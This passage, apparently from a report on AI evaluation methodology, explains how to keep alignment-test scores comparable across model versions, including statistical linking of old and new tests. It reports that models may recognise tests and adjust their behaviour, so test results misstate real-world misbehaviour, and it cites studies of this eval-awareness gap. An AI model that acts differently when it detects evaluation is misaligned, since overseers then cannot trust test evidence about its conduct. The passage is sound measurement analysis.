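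A change in what the team wants is harder to correct for. A test written to reward complete answers may be the wrong standard once users prefer short ones. The frozen test still accurately measures how far the system has moved from its old goal, but the team can tell whether the move was an improvement only by judging it afresh.

### Models that recognise a test

A frozen test of behaviour also depends on the model acting in the test as it would in normal use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as one of the company's three main methods, along with monitoring and audits, but warns that a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour to what it thinks is being measured. The results can then overstate or understate how often the model will misbehave in practice. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's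 finding that models get better at recognising tests with each generation, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six OpenAI models they studied did worse in a safety test than in comparable situations from real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved the results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are too few to establish a general rule.

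Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make behavioural tests weaker evidence.

A constant gap between behaviour in tests and in real use would do little harm to a team looking for drift, since it would cancel when the team compared two versions. But if newer models detect the test more often, the gap changes. Suppose two successive models both behave properly in 90% of real cases, but in 80% and 70% of test cases respectively. The test would show a 10-point loss that no user experienced. Better behaviour in the test could also hide a real decline. Running the old model beside the new one does not help, because the two react to the test differently.

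### Replacing a reference without losing the scale

OpenAI's answer is to make tests more realistic as models improve. But a score of 84% on a new test cannot be compared directly with 88% on the old one. If the original version still runs, the team can give it the new test too and compare the versions there, with the usual paired error of 0.45 point. Otherwise it needs an overlap, in which at least one later version takes both tests:

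total change = (new release − linking version, on the new test) + (linking version − original, on the old test)

Each bracket has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). If the tests use separate questions, one replacement doubles the variance, and k replacements multiply it by k + 1. With σ = 1 point and ρ = 0.9, the standard error rises from 0.45 points to 0.63 after one replacement and 1.41 after nine, the same as if the two versions had answered entirely different questions.

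If the old test has bias B, the mean squared error is 0.2 + B² when the team keeps that test and 0.4 when it switches to an unbiased one. Switching therefore gives a lower error once B exceeds 0.45 point. If reuse adds 0.1 point of bias per release, B would pass that level after five releases. The team can estimate B by comparing scores on the old test with scores on a small set of new questions.

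The calculation assumes that the linking version's score on the old test is accurate. If the team had chosen that version for its high score and the score was 2 points too high, every later figure on the linked scale would also be 2 points too high. A better link uses several versions of different quality that the team never selected with the old test. On the rebuilt image tests, gains were larger than on the originals, so a fixed correction taken from one model would have been wrong for better or worse models. With several versions, the team can fit a line between the two scales.

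Linking does not work if newer models recognise the old test and earlier ones do not, because the correction then depends on the version. Hsu and Arnesen's approach of comparing test results with similar decisions in real use suits this problem better, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two directly.
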